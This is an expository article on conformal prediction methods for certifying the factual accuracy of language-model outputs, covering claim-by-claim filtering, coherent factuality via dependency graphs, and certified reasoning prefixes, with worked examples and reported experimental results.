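# Statistical guarantees for language-model outputs whose steps depend on one another

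## How conformal methods certify a model's output, and why dependence is a problem

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for bounding the error rate of a predictive model's output. The methods don't require knowing how the model works or what distribution the data follow. The user picks the largest acceptable error rate, α, and the method uses past cases with known answers to set how cautious the output has to be. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the idea from the late 1990s for ordinary prediction problems such as classification. In classification, the output is a set of possible labels, and an error means that the true label is missing from the set.

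A set of possible labels makes little sense for the prose that large language models produce. One approach, published in 2024, splits an answer into claims (single statements) and deletes the doubtful ones until what remains is free of error at the promised rate. This works well when the claims don't depend on one another. But many outputs, such as proofs, calculations and series of actions by an agent (a model that calls tools and acts on the results), consist of steps that are only as reliable as the steps they depend on. Researchers disagree about what a guarantee for these outputs should cover: a set of claims with all their premises, an initial stretch of the reasoning, the agent's whole run, or each step separately. The proposals share a small set of statistical tools.

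### Exchangeability and the calibration set

Suppose experts have marked the errors in n past outputs of a model. These labelled outputs form the calibration set. The model then answers a new question, and nobody has checked the answer. The aim is to use the n labelled outputs to say something reliable about output n+1.

The argument needs one assumption, that the n+1 examples are exchangeable, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines as having the same joint distribution in any order. This is weaker than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, because if one card is the ace of spades, the others cannot be. Questions drawn at random from a single pool satisfy the assumption, but it fails if the calibration questions are about school algebra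 and the questions in use are about tax law.

An "example" here is a whole question with its answer. Answers can be exchangeable with one another even if the steps inside each answer depend on each other in any way. So the difficulty with reasoning starts from what people count as an error, not from a violation of exchangeability.

### Split conformal prediction

Each calibration example receives one number, its nonconformity score. For a filter on text, the score is how strict the cut-off must be for that example's output to be error-free. The rule that produces the scores must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels. The method is called "split" because it uses one portion of the data to build the rule and a separate portion to choose the cut-off.

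To choose it, sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the kth, where k is (n+1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. If P is the probability that the new example's score falls at or below this cut-off, then

1 − α ≤ P ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

To prove this, suppose first that no two of the n+1 scores are equal. Because the examples are exchangeable, so are their scores, and the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n+1. It is at or below the kth smallest calibration score exactly when its rank among all n+1 scores is k or less, which has probability k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n+1). If some scores are tied, the lower bound still holds but the upper bound can fail, so implementers often add a little random noise to the scores.

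With 19 labelled answers and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1 − α) = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest score. The new score can fall in any of 20 places relative to the other 19 (below the smallest, between two neighbours, or above the largest). All 20 are equally likely and 18 of them are at or below the cut-off, so the probability that the new score is at or below the cut-off is exactly 90%. With 20 labelled answers, the product is 18.9, which rounds up to 19, and the probability becomes 19/21, or about 90.5%.

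The proof relies on the ranks of the scores, so the bound would hold even if the scores were random noise. But the output would be much less useful, because the prediction sets would be enormous or, for text, the method would remove nearly all of the answer.

The number of calibration examples limits how small α can be. With the same 19 answers, α = 0.05 sets the cut-off at the largest score, but α = 0.04 would require the 20th smallest of 19 scores. By convention the cut-off is then infinite, so a classifier returns every possible label and a text filter removes every claim from the answer. In general, n examples cannot support an α below 1/(n+1), because the new case has a 1/(n+1) chance of being worse than every calibration example. An error rate of 1% therefore requires at least 99 labelled examples, and 0.1% requires 999, which is a lot of work if an expert must read a long derivation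 to label each one.

The probability P is also an average over the random choice of both the calibration examples and the new case, which statisticians call a marginal guarantee. A user who calibrates once and keeps the same cut-off for a year has a particular success rate that may be above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, show that for independent draws this rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For the 19 answers above, this is Beta(18, 2). Its mean is 90%, but about one calibration set in twelve yields a true success rate under 80%. With 1,000 examples, the rate typically lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 for most purposes. The marginal guarantee does not apply to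 any particular group of questions or to a single case.

### Conformal risk control

Pass or fail is a crude verdict on a long answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to graded losses. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on example i at threshold λ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that the loss can only rise as the threshold loosens. Their procedure takes the loosest threshold for which

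(1 + L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n+1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on the new example is then at most α.

The 1 in the numerator represents the new example's loss, set to the largest value it could take. If we also knew the actual loss, we could pick the loosest threshold at which the average loss over all n+1 examples is at most α. Because the examples are exchangeable, the new example's expected loss at that threshold equals the group's average, which is at most α. The real threshold is at least as strict, because it is computed using the largest possible loss for the new example. A stricter threshold cannot raise the loss, so the new example's expected loss at the real threshold is also at most α.

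In the running example, with 19 answers and α = 0.1, the total calibration loss can be at most 1, since (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1. If the loss is 1 for an answer that contains an error and 0 otherwise, one of the 19 answers can fail, which matches the 18th-smallest rule. With a graded loss, ten answers could each have a loss of 0.1. Even when the calibration set has no errors, the left-hand side is 1/(n+1), so the same floor on α applies here. When no threshold qualifies, the method uses the strictest one available.

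The condition that loss never falls as the threshold loosens is easy to break with text. It holds if the loss is the number of false claims that remain divided by the number of claims in the original answer. Dividing by the number of claims that remain seems more natural, but it breaks the condition because deleting a true claim raises the proportion of false ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed losses without this property for which the procedure's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever α the user chose. They also showed that the guarantee can be restored by replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one, though the chosen threshold may be far stricter than necessary if the original loss fluctuates a lot.

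Two papers study this condition further. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares the repair with a variant that adjusts the average loss curve instead of each example's own. The variant gives a lower curve, but it applies the level α directly, without the finite-sample correction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the classical proof into two steps. A loss that moves in one direction makes the chosen threshold stable when the data change by one example, and this stability alone is enough to control the risk. The risk can therefore also be controlled for losses that go up and down, if the threshold can be shown to be stable by other means.

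### Filtering a language model's claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, brought split conformal prediction to open-ended text by using a single output to represent a set of statements. Returning a set of candidate answers that contains a correct one had not worked well, because there are far too many possible texts to score and the resulting sets are hard to act on. In their method, the set consists of every statement that implies the output. For the output "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", it includes "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky" and countless other more specific statements. The output is correct exactly when the truth is in this set. Deleting claims makes the output vaguer and enlarges the set, just as adding labels enlarges a prediction set in classification. An output that claims nothing is always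 correct, because every statement implies it.

In their implementation, GPT-4 answered the question and was then prompted to break its answer into small, independent claims. To score the claims, the researchers sampled five more answers to the same question at temperature 1.0, a setting that lets the wording and content vary, and had GPT-4 count how many of the five supported each claim. The rationale is that correct claims tend to recur across answers, while made-up ones tend to vary. The filter dropped claims that scored below the cut-off, and GPT-4 merged the rest into prose.

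Calibration assigns each labelled answer a number, the lowest cut-off such that no false claim remains at that cut-off or any stricter one. If an answer has four claims with agreement scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the claim scoring 3 is false, the cut-off has to be above 3, which also removes the true claim scoring 1. As described earlier, the procedure then sorts the n numbers, takes the one in position (n+1)(1 − α), rounded up, and applies it to every new answer.

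One number can sum up an entire answer because the sets of surviving claims are nested. Raising the cut-off only removes claims, so a false claim that has been removed does not come back. If the new answer's score is at or below the cut-off, the filtered answer contains no false claim, and by the rank argument this happens with probability at least 1 − α. Mohri and Hashimoto need nesting only for the upper bound. Their definition of the score already requires the output to be correct at every stricter cut-off, so the lower bound holds even for a method that rewrites the answer at each level and might reintroduce an error. With nesting, the filtered answer is correct exactly when the score is at or below the cut-off, and the upper bound of 1 − α + 1/(n+1) follows as well.

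They also proved a lower bound for a softer target, under which an answer passes if at least a chosen fraction of its remaining claims is true. The upper bound does not extend to this target because removing a true claim can lower the fraction, as discussed under risk control. The softer target brought little improvement in their experiments.

They tested the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets, FActScore (requests for biographies), Natural Questions (real Google queries) and MATH (mathematics problems). They labelled the claims themselves, using Google as the reference, because they had found extensive errors in earlier crowd-sourced labels. They counted subjective claims as acceptable and unverifiable ones as wrong. The share of answers with no wrong claims rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore, from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions and from 75% to 95% on MATH. These are the headline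 figures; in the results section, the FActScore starting point is nearer 25%.

The method removed around half of the claims on FActScore. On Natural Questions it removed roughly a quarter of the claims for a gain of about 15 percentage points, and on MATH it removed only about a tenth for a similar gain. These results are for GPT-4 at the turn of 2023 to 2024, so what they show about the model itself is of historical interest.

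The samples were also small, with 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing. Over 1,000 random splits, the average success rate tracked the target closely, but the rate on single splits had a standard deviation of about 0.09. Twenty-five calibration answers are too few for an α below 1/26, or just under 4%.

### Judging each claim alone

Each label in this scheme applies to a single claim, and Mohri and Hashimoto assume that a merged answer is correct exactly when every claim in it is correct. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) named this standard "independent factuality" in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*.

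Filtering claims one at a time works well for recall tasks. One of the filtered biographies in the 2024 experiments concerns Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, whom GPT-4 had described at some length as an activist, historian and party politician. The filter kept the claims that he was born in 1848, was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia, and died in 1933. The evidence for his year of death is in an archive or an encyclopaedia, so removing a sentence about his party does not weaken it. A rule that removed claims in groups would discard true facts here with no benefit.

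Labelling also takes less work when each claim can be judged on its own. An annotator judges each claim once, and those judgements determine whether each shortened version of the answer that calibration might consider is correct. If a claim's correctness depended on the other claims in the answer, annotators might have to judge each version separately. Rubin-Toles and colleagues reject independent factuality for reasoning but accept that it may be appropriate for pure recall, such as biographies.

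Mohri and Hashimoto applied the same filter to mathematics, and their printed example happens to suit it. The problem is to evaluate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 evaluated the middle term as i instead of −i, and so arrived at 3i. The filter removed the incorrect evaluation and the wrong total, leaving i + i⁻²⁵ + i, with one term still to work out. The remaining steps were still valid without the deleted one, because each power can be evaluated independently.

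Most derivations are not laid out like that. Rubin-Toles and colleagues show a model's solution to a problem about points on a line, two of them with unknown coordinates p and q. Step 1 finds the slope from one pair of points, −3/2. Step 2 finds it from another pair, as −9/(p − 2). Step 3 begins "setting these equal" and solves for p. The model makes its mistake later, when it solves (q + 5)/11 = −3/2 and gets −16.5 instead of −21.5. Filtering claim by claim at α = 0.1 removed the erroneous claims, but it also removed Step 2, which was true. The filtered output still meets the standard of independent factuality, even though Step 3 now refers to two slopes and the reader can see only one.

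A better score would have kept Step 2, but even a perfect score can leave a claim without support. In a made-up example, a model is asked whether 221 is prime. It writes that 221 = 11 × 21, that 221 therefore has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and that 221 is therefore not prime. The first claim is false, because 11 × 21 = 231, but the other two are true, because 221 = 13 × 17. A filter with a perfect score deletes only the first claim, and calibration counts the result as a success because every remaining claim is true. But the reader now sees no support for the claim that 221 has such a divisor, and the only support the model gave for it was wrong. A smaller α would not help, because the filtered output contains no error under this standard. Detecting the problem requires a different definition of error. One option is what Rubin-Toles and colleagues call coherent factuality, which also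 requires each claim to be deducible from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge.

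## Certifying claims together with everything they rest on

### Coherent factuality

Coherent factuality is a property of an ordered list of claims, because each claim can draw only on the ones before it. A derivation, for example, has to define a variable before using it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues call the accepted background knowledge the ground truth, and it can vary by question. Annotators can usually treat the irrationality of √2 as known, but not when the question asks for a proof of it.

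Rubin-Toles and colleagues don't formally define "deducible", because a step that is immediate to a professional mathematician may be a leap for a schoolchild. In the example about 221, after the filter deletes the false factorisation, a reader who knows that 13 × 17 = 221 can still deduce that 221 has a divisor other than 1 and itself, but for other readers that claim has no support. Any guarantee of coherent factuality therefore depends on the annotators' standard of deducibility, and labels meant for mathematicians may not suit a textbook.

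A coherently factual output contains no false claims, because whatever follows from the ground truth is true. It can still be irrelevant, since a list of well-supported remarks about another topic would pass. Rubin-Toles and colleagues saw no need to rule this out because the models they studied always tried to answer the question.

### Building the candidate outputs

Filtering by this standard requires a record of which claims support which. Rubin-Toles and colleagues use a deducibility graph, a directed graph without cycles in which an edge runs from one claim to another if the second uses the first. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it rests on, directly or through other claims. A perfect graph would also link claims to the ground truth, so the filter could return every claim that descends from the ground truth, without calibration. In practice, a language model generates the graph.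 This graph shows which claims rely on others but not whether they are true, so the method still needs a risk score for each claim and a calibrated cut-off.

Consider an invented question. A rectangular garden measures 12 m by 5 m. A cable from corner to corner costs 3 dollars a metre, and a fence around the edge costs 1 dollar a metre. What is the total cost? A model answers with five claims, which have these (also invented) risk scores:

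1. The sides are 12 m and 5 m long (risk 0.1).
2. The diagonal is 13 m long (risk 0.4).
3. The cable costs 39 dollars (risk 0.2).
4. The fence costs 34 dollars (risk 0.3).
5. The total is 73 dollars (risk 0.25).

The edges are 1→2, 2→3, 1→4, 3→5 and 4→5. The diagonal and the fence both depend on the sides, the cable depends on the diagonal, and the total depends on the cable and the fence.

The algorithm uses each risk score as a threshold, from smallest to largest. At each threshold it keeps the claims whose risk is at or below the threshold, then goes through them from premises to conclusions and deletes any claim with a missing ancestor. It records the remaining set and the threshold. It also records the empty set, with a threshold of −∞, so an answer with m claims produces at most m + 1 candidates. Every candidate is ancestor-closed, meaning that it contains everything its claims rest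 on.

| Threshold | Claims at or below the threshold | Claims left after deleting those with a missing ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | none | none |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1, 3, 5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 4 |
| 0.4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

At a threshold of 0.3, a filter that judges each claim alone keeps {1, 3, 4, 5}, so its output gives the cable's cost but not its length. The ancestor-closed filter also deletes claim 3 because claim 2 is missing, then claim 5 because claims 2 and 3 are missing, and returns {1, 4}.

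The deletion step keeps a claim exactly when its own risk and the risks of all its ancestors are at or below the threshold. The procedure therefore gives each claim the highest risk among itself and its ancestors, which raises claims 3 and 5 to 0.4 in the example. So the candidates can only grow as the threshold loosens, just as they do when a filter judges claims separately.

### Scoring an answer and choosing the cut-off

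Now suppose the model had found the diagonal by adding the two sides. The diagonal in claim 2 is then 17 m, the cable cost in claim 3 is 51 dollars, and the total in claim 5 is 85 dollars. If the risk scores stay the same, the candidates {1} and {1, 4} are still coherently factual, and the first candidate to fail is the full list at threshold 0.4. Rubin-Toles and colleagues summarise an answer by the threshold r of its first failing candidate, which they describe as the maximum tolerable risk. Here r = 0.4. An answer with no failing candidate has r = ∞.

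A filter that judges claims one at a time would already fail on this answer at 0.2, because it would admit the false price of the cable there. Under the ancestor rule, a filter cannot admit that price before it admits the false diagonal.

A high r means that a loose cut-off is safe, so r runs in the opposite direction from a nonconformity score, and the method applies ordinary split conformal prediction to 1 − r instead. The resulting risk cut-off t is the jth smallest tolerable risk r among the n calibration answers, where j is (n+1)α rounded down. With 19 calibration answers and α = 0.1, j is 2, so t is the second smallest. For a new answer, the filter returns the candidate with the largest threshold strictly below t.

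If t is 0.35, the filter keeps only claims 1 and 4 of the garden answer, which are correct whether the diagonal is right or wrong. If t is 0.45, the filter returns all five claims, and with the 17 m diagonal this output is one of the failures that α allows for.

The individual risks come from the agreement count that Mohri and Hashimoto used, reversed so that a claim found in few of the five alternative answers gets a high risk. This score, σ_ind, takes no account of the graph. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried a version they call descendant weighting:

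σ(v) = (1 − β) σ_ind(v) + β · median{σ_ind(v′) : v′ is a descendant of v}.

They set β = 0.5, so a claim's risk is halfway between its own score and the median score of the claims that rest on it. The idea is that if the conclusions drawn from a claim keep turning up in other answers, the claim itself is probably sound.

In the garden example, claim 2 has a score of 0.4, and its descendants, claims 3 and 5, have scores of 0.2 and 0.25. The median of the descendants' scores is 0.225, so the new risk of claim 2 is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.225 = 0.3125. A cut-off of 0.35 now keeps the whole answer, which is better if the diagonal is right and worse if it is wrong. Calibration adjusts the cut-off according to how often each case occurs. The weighting matters more here than it would for biographies, because giving a premise too high a risk also removes every claim that depends on it.

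Rubin-Toles and colleagues chose β = 0.5 after trying values between 0 and 1. Strictly, this choice should be made on problems outside the calibration set, since the proof holds only if the score does not depend on the calibration labels. They report that small changes in β had little effect on performance, so reusing the calibration problems would probably do little harm.

### Why the guarantee holds

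The main theorem gives a lower bound. The filtered output is coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α.

Let r be the tolerable risk of the new answer. By the rank argument for split conformal prediction, its score 1 − r is at or below the kth smallest calibration score, or equivalently r ≥ t, with probability at least 1 − α. The filter returns a candidate whose threshold is strictly below t, so when r ≥ t, that threshold is also strictly below r. Since r is the threshold of the first failing candidate, every candidate with a threshold below r is coherently factual, including the output.

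The proof uses exchangeability and the definition of r, but does not require the graph's edges to be correct. A bad graph produces bad candidates for the calibration answers as well as for the new one. Annotators mark the bad calibration candidates as failures, which makes the cut-off stricter. The bound would hold even with random edges, provided that the same procedure drew the graph for every answer, but the output would be shorter.

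There is also an upper bound of 1 − α + 1/(n+1), which limits how far the filter can overshoot its target and so how much it deletes unnecessarily. This bound also requires the converse, that the output fails whenever r < t. This takes two assumptions beyond the usual condition that no two scores are tied.

The upper bound assumes, among other things, that the graph is valid. Roughly, this means that a claim's ancestors are enough to support it and that a failing candidate cannot become coherent again as it grows. Suppose all five claims in the garden answer are true, but GPT-4o omits the edge from the diagonal to the cable. At threshold 0.2 the candidate is now {1, 3}, and an annotator rejects it because nothing explains the price of the cable. At 0.4 the candidate is the full answer, which is correct. The tolerable risk is 0.2, so calibration treats this answer as a failure at any higher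 cut-off, although a cut-off of 0.45 would return a correct output. If this happens often, the true success rate rises above the upper bound.

The other assumption is that every answer contains an error, so that r is always finite. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are free of errors and the user asks for a success rate of only 70%. With a valid graph, deleting claims from an error-free answer can't make it incoherent, so the filter succeeds at least 80% of the time. Rubin-Toles and colleagues note that the upper bound still holds approximately if the share of answers with an error is above α. As models make fewer errors, this condition rules out more values of α that a user might choose. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) re-ran the method on answers of which only 18.8% contained an error. The cut-off reached its loosest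 value at an α of about 0.19.

### Pruning after ordinary filtering

A simpler procedure is to run the claim-by-claim filter and then delete every remaining claim that rests, directly or indirectly, on a removed one. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tested this, calling it "post-hoc filtering".

The first stage leaves only true claims with probability at least 1 − α. The second stage cannot add a false claim, and it leaves each remaining claim with all of its ancestors in the graph. The lower bound therefore also holds for coherent factuality, but there it depends on the quality of the graph. If GPT-4o missed an edge, the second stage could keep a claim without its support, and no annotator would have checked for this during calibration.

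However, the procedure sets a stricter cut-off than it needs to. In the garden answer with the 17 m diagonal, claim-by-claim calibration records the first failure at 0.2, where the false price of the cable enters. But at every threshold from 0.2 up to 0.4, the second stage would have deleted that price because the diagonal is missing. Calibration therefore counts failures that no reader would see. A user who asks for a 90% success rate gets a higher one, but loses true claims as a result.

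The experiments also showed that pruning afterwards kept about as many claims as the subgraph method at the same achieved level of factuality, but fewer at the same level requested by the user. A user could find the right α by trial and error and get similar results from either method, but would then need extra labelled answers to confirm the success rate.

### Experiments on MATH and FELM

For the MATH competition problems, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reused the GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had already split into claims. They also used GPT-4 to generate the alternative answers for the risk scores. They used GPT-4o to produce the graphs, because this proved harder than splitting an answer into claims. The prompt included two worked examples and instructions to record what each claim relied on, even where the reasoning was wrong. The researchers took further word problems from FELM,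 a benchmark of model responses with human labels for factual errors. They then repeated the MATH experiment using the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to produce the answers, claims and graphs.

Running the queries for the 50 calibration examples cost less than 5 dollars with the GPT models and less than 70 cents with Llama. The labels took more effort, and the researchers used two kinds.

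For the silver-standard labels, annotators judged one claim at a time, asking whether it would be true if all its ancestors in the graph were true. In the garden answer with the 17 m diagonal, only claim 2 fails this test. Claim 3 passes because 17 m of cable would cost 51 dollars. A candidate counts as coherent if it is ancestor-closed and contains no claim that failed. For the gold-standard labels, annotators read a whole subset of claims and judged its coherence directly, without using the graph. An answer with m claims requires only m silver judgements. It has 2ᵐ subsets, so the number of gold labels could grow exponentially in the worst case, although a single fixed risk score produces at most m + 1 candidates.

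The choice of labels affects what the theorem covers. With gold labels, the lower bound applies to coherence as the annotators understand it, and the graph need not be correct. Silver labels are based on the assumption that the graph is correct, so with them the bound applies only to coherence according to the graph. If the graph lacks an edge, the resulting gap won't show up in the silver labels either.

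The researchers had both kinds of label for MATH, so they could test how much this matters. They calibrated with silver labels and checked the outputs against gold ones, and the success rate stayed between the two theoretical bounds at every level they tried. FELM had only silver labels, and the success rate there departed slightly from the target. The researchers attribute this to possible errors in the graphs or to the lack of gold labels. When they judged the claim-by-claim filter's outputs for coherence, it fell short of its target on both datasets, and on FELM it did so at every α.

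The filter kept close to 80% of the claims on MATH at 90% factuality, and nearly 90% at 85%. Removing about a fifth of the claims thus raised the share of outputs without errors from 72% to 90%. Descendant weighting did best at small values of α, where it kept at least 40% of the claims at every factuality level. The method depends on a sensible graph. Replacing the graph with a simple chain of claims generally reduced retention on MATH, and GPT-4o could not draw meaningful graphs for biographies.

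An output can keep a high share of its claims and still lack the final answer. At α = 0.1, 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer. In the other 36%, the reasoning was sound but stopped before the answer. The claim-by-claim filter also had a rate of 64%, so the stricter standard did not lower it.

The two filters sometimes delete different claims from the same answer. One problem was to find the annual interest rate at which 1,000 dollars grows to 1,225 dollars in three years. The claim-by-claim filter deleted the compound interest formula but kept the step "Substituting the given values into the formula". The coherent filter kept the formula and returned 13 claims, compared with 11 from the claim-by-claim filter. Another problem was to find the smallest x at which √((x − 3)² − (x − 8)²) is defined. Both filters kept the step that factorises the expression under the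 root. The claim-by-claim filter also kept the correct answer, 11/2, but deleted the simplified inequality that leads to it, (2x − 11)(5) ≥ 0. The coherent filter kept that inequality but deleted the answer, so its output is less useful to someone who only wants the number.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tested whether the coherent outputs are easier to check. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rather than human readers, look for errors in pairs of outputs, one from each filter, choosing pairs in which both outputs contained a false claim or neither did. When GPT-4o judged GPT-4's outputs, it raised false alarms on 17% of the coherent ones and 32% of the others, and it missed errors in 2% and 5%, respectively. The coherent outputs also did better with the other combinations of writer and judge, though the differences were only a few points when Llama judged its own outputs. Some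 of the false alarms were probably complaints about missing steps, which the coherent filter prevents.

### Asking the model to complete the filtered answer

A filtered answer can also be used to generate a new one. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original question with the surviving claims and asked it to fill in the rest. They counted the new answer as correct only if all the new claims and reasoning were correct. GPT-4's original error rate was 28%.

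| α | Error rate after completing coherent text | Error rate after completing independently filtered text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 18.8% |

The difference is largest at α = 0.05, where both filters delete the most. This may be because a few connected steps still give the model something to continue from, while the same number of scattered steps doesn't. The samples were small, however. On 50 problems, error rates of 10% and 26% would mean five and thirteen wrong answers. The experiment also didn't test GPT-4 revising its complete original answer, so part of the improvement may come from having a second attempt, although this can't explain the gap between the two kinds of filtered text.

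A later test with smaller models had the opposite result. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, applied the method to finished answers in a setting where the model could add further reasoning steps. They tested three models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, with a target of 80%. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the procedure corrected about 12% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 70% of the right ones. For all three models, on both GSM8K and MATH, the share of right answers spoiled was larger than the share of wrong answers corrected. The exact figures deserve caution because Wang and colleagues were comparing the method with a rival of their own, and two of the models answered only 50 questions each. A small model that loses correct steps may be unable to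 reconstruct them, and the benefit that Rubin-Toles and colleagues found probably depends on a model as capable as GPT-4.

### Retention with other models and scores

The theorem holds for any model and any risk score, but it does not limit how much text the filter deletes. The 80% figure comes from GPT-4's answers to one set of problems, with graphs from GPT-4o.

Hittesdorf and colleagues repeated the procedure on 202 MATH problems with answers from GPT-5-mini, a newer model. They tuned β separately for each α so that the original frequency-based score would perform as well as possible. At α = 0.10, the filter met its target almost exactly, with 89.7% of outputs coherent, but kept only 3.33 of an average 7.3 claims per problem, or about 46%. At α = 0.05, it kept 1.44 claims, or about 20%.

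These answers contained fewer errors than GPT-4's, which should have made it easier to keep more text. The problems and annotators also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model. But one case suggests that the risk score contributed to the loss of text. GPT-5-mini solved a problem in 12 correct claims using Vieta's formulas, which relate the coefficients of a polynomial to its roots. The alternative answers rarely used this method, so key steps had a frequency of zero, and at α = 0.06 the filter deleted all 12 claims. A score based on agreement between answers penalises valid but unusual steps, and the ancestor rule extends the penalty to every claim that depends on them. Hittesdorf and colleagues kept more claims with a score trained for the purpose.

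Retention was lower still on a set of general-knowledge questions. Wang and colleagues found that the method kept an average of 17% of the claims and returned nothing for many answers. Each empty output counts as a success because it is coherently factual by definition.

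## Certifying reasoning up to a stopping point

The ancestor-closed filter needs a dependency graph for every answer. A simpler rule needs no graph and keeps the reasoning up to some step, discarding the rest. If the model wrote its premises before its conclusions, every step the rule keeps still has the premises it depends on.

This rule also makes labelling easier. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on models trained to check reasoning, treats a stretch of reasoning that contains a logical error as wrong however it continues. Later steps inherit the error, so there is no clear way to label each one correct or incorrect. In the garden example with the 17 m diagonal, one annotator might mark the 51-dollar cable as wrong, while another might accept it as a valid calculation from a wrong length. If the output must end before the first error, annotators can stop reading once they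 find that error.

### Choosing where to cut

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) turns this rule into a procedure called CROP. A scoring method fixed in advance gives a risk score to each step of a finished trace, which is a model's written reasoning divided into steps. CROP keeps the longest initial stretch of steps whose scores are all at or below a threshold λ. The loss is 1 if that stretch contains a step the annotators marked as wrong, and 0 otherwise. Conformal risk control picks the largest λ that the calibration traces allow, so the probability that the returned stretch contains a marked error is at most α.

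One example is a GSM8K problem about a boy with 90 Pokémon cards, 40 of them water cards. He loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the question is how likely a random card is to be a water card. The model correctly counts the original 90 cards and the 32 remaining water cards, and these steps have risk scores of 0.004 and 0.000. It then gives the new total as 104 instead of 96, and this step scores 0.473. The calibrated threshold is 0.156, so CROP cuts the trace at this step. The last four steps use the wrong total to reach a wrong answer of 31%, but they all score 0.043 or less, so a filter that applied the same threshold to each step separately would have kept them.

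Raising λ can lengthen the stretch but never shorten it, so a wrong step, once included, stays included. The loss for each trace therefore switches from 0 to 1 at most once, when λ reaches the highest risk score among the steps up to and including the first error. Suppose a trace has scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, and the third step is the first wrong one. The loss becomes 1 at λ = 0.3, even though the wrong step scores only 0.2, because the stretch cannot get past the second step at any lower threshold.

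Calibration uses only this one number per trace, so the steps within a trace can depend on one another in any way.

CROP's rule is equivalent to an ancestor-closed filter on a graph in which every step depends on all the steps before it. This graph cannot omit a dependency on an earlier step, but the guarantee still covers only errors as the annotators define them.

### Results on six datasets

Cheung and colleagues tested CROP at α = 0.05 on six datasets, with step labels from sources including human annotators, automatic checks and stronger language models. They compared random risk scores with scores from several verifiers. One was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, which is trained to judge each step of a solution. The others were regressions on features of the text, and some also used signals from inside a language model or the process reward model's score.

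| Dataset | Traces | Steps marked wrong | Kept with random scores | Kept with the most effective scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,500 | 3.4% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 7.3% | 27.2% | 81.7% |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 | 6.6% | 9.8% | 46.7% |
| Math-Shepherd | 10,000 | 47.6% | 2.5% | 28.1% |
| PRMBench | 5,000 | 15.9% | 8.7% | 21.8% |
| PRM800K | 8,000 | 4.2% | 20.5% | 89.5% |

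Even with random scores, only 4.3% to 5.4% of the returned stretches contained an error. How much text CROP kept depended on the scores and on how common errors were. On PRMBench, 96.4% of the test traces contain an error, so even a perfect verifier would have to cut nearly all of them short. On Arithmetic, only about 8% do, so at α = 0.1 CROP could return every trace whole.

The PRM800K result is weak evidence of how well the verifiers check mathematics. A regression on surface features, such as a step's length, punctuation and position, kept 89.0% of the steps there, almost as many as the best scores did.

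### Partial traces compared with whole traces

A cruder alternative to CROP accepts or rejects each trace as a whole. Cheung and colleagues calibrated both methods at α = 0.05 with the same risk scores. On GSM8K, CROP kept 81.6% of the steps and the whole-trace rule kept 77.9%. They also measured how far each cut fell from the ideal one, just before the first error, as a percentage of the trace's length. This boundary deviation averaged 11.7% for CROP and 15.9% for the whole-trace rule. On Arithmetic, CROP kept 97.2% of the steps and the whole-trace rule kept 95.8%, with boundary deviations of 2.3% and 4.5%.

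The advantage on GSM8K disappeared at α = 0.025, where CROP kept 54.2% and the whole-trace rule 56.4%, a difference within the variation between data splits. One possible reason is that CROP needs a stricter threshold. If the whole-trace rule judges a trace by its riskiest step, a high score after the first error is enough to reject the trace. CROP has to stop at or before the error, so a later high score doesn't help. On the two datasets pooled, with the process reward model's scores, CROP returned fewer traces in full (83.7% against 86.5%) but kept more of the steps overall (89.8% against 85.6%).

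Cheung and colleagues also used the stretches CROP returned as starting points for a second attempt. They gave four models either the question alone, the full trace, the trace only if the whole-trace rule had accepted it, or CROP's stretch. CROP's stretch led to more correct answers than the best alternative in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest gains were 5.5 and 5.3 percentage points, both on Arithmetic. In the other three combinations, CROP was behind by about one point.

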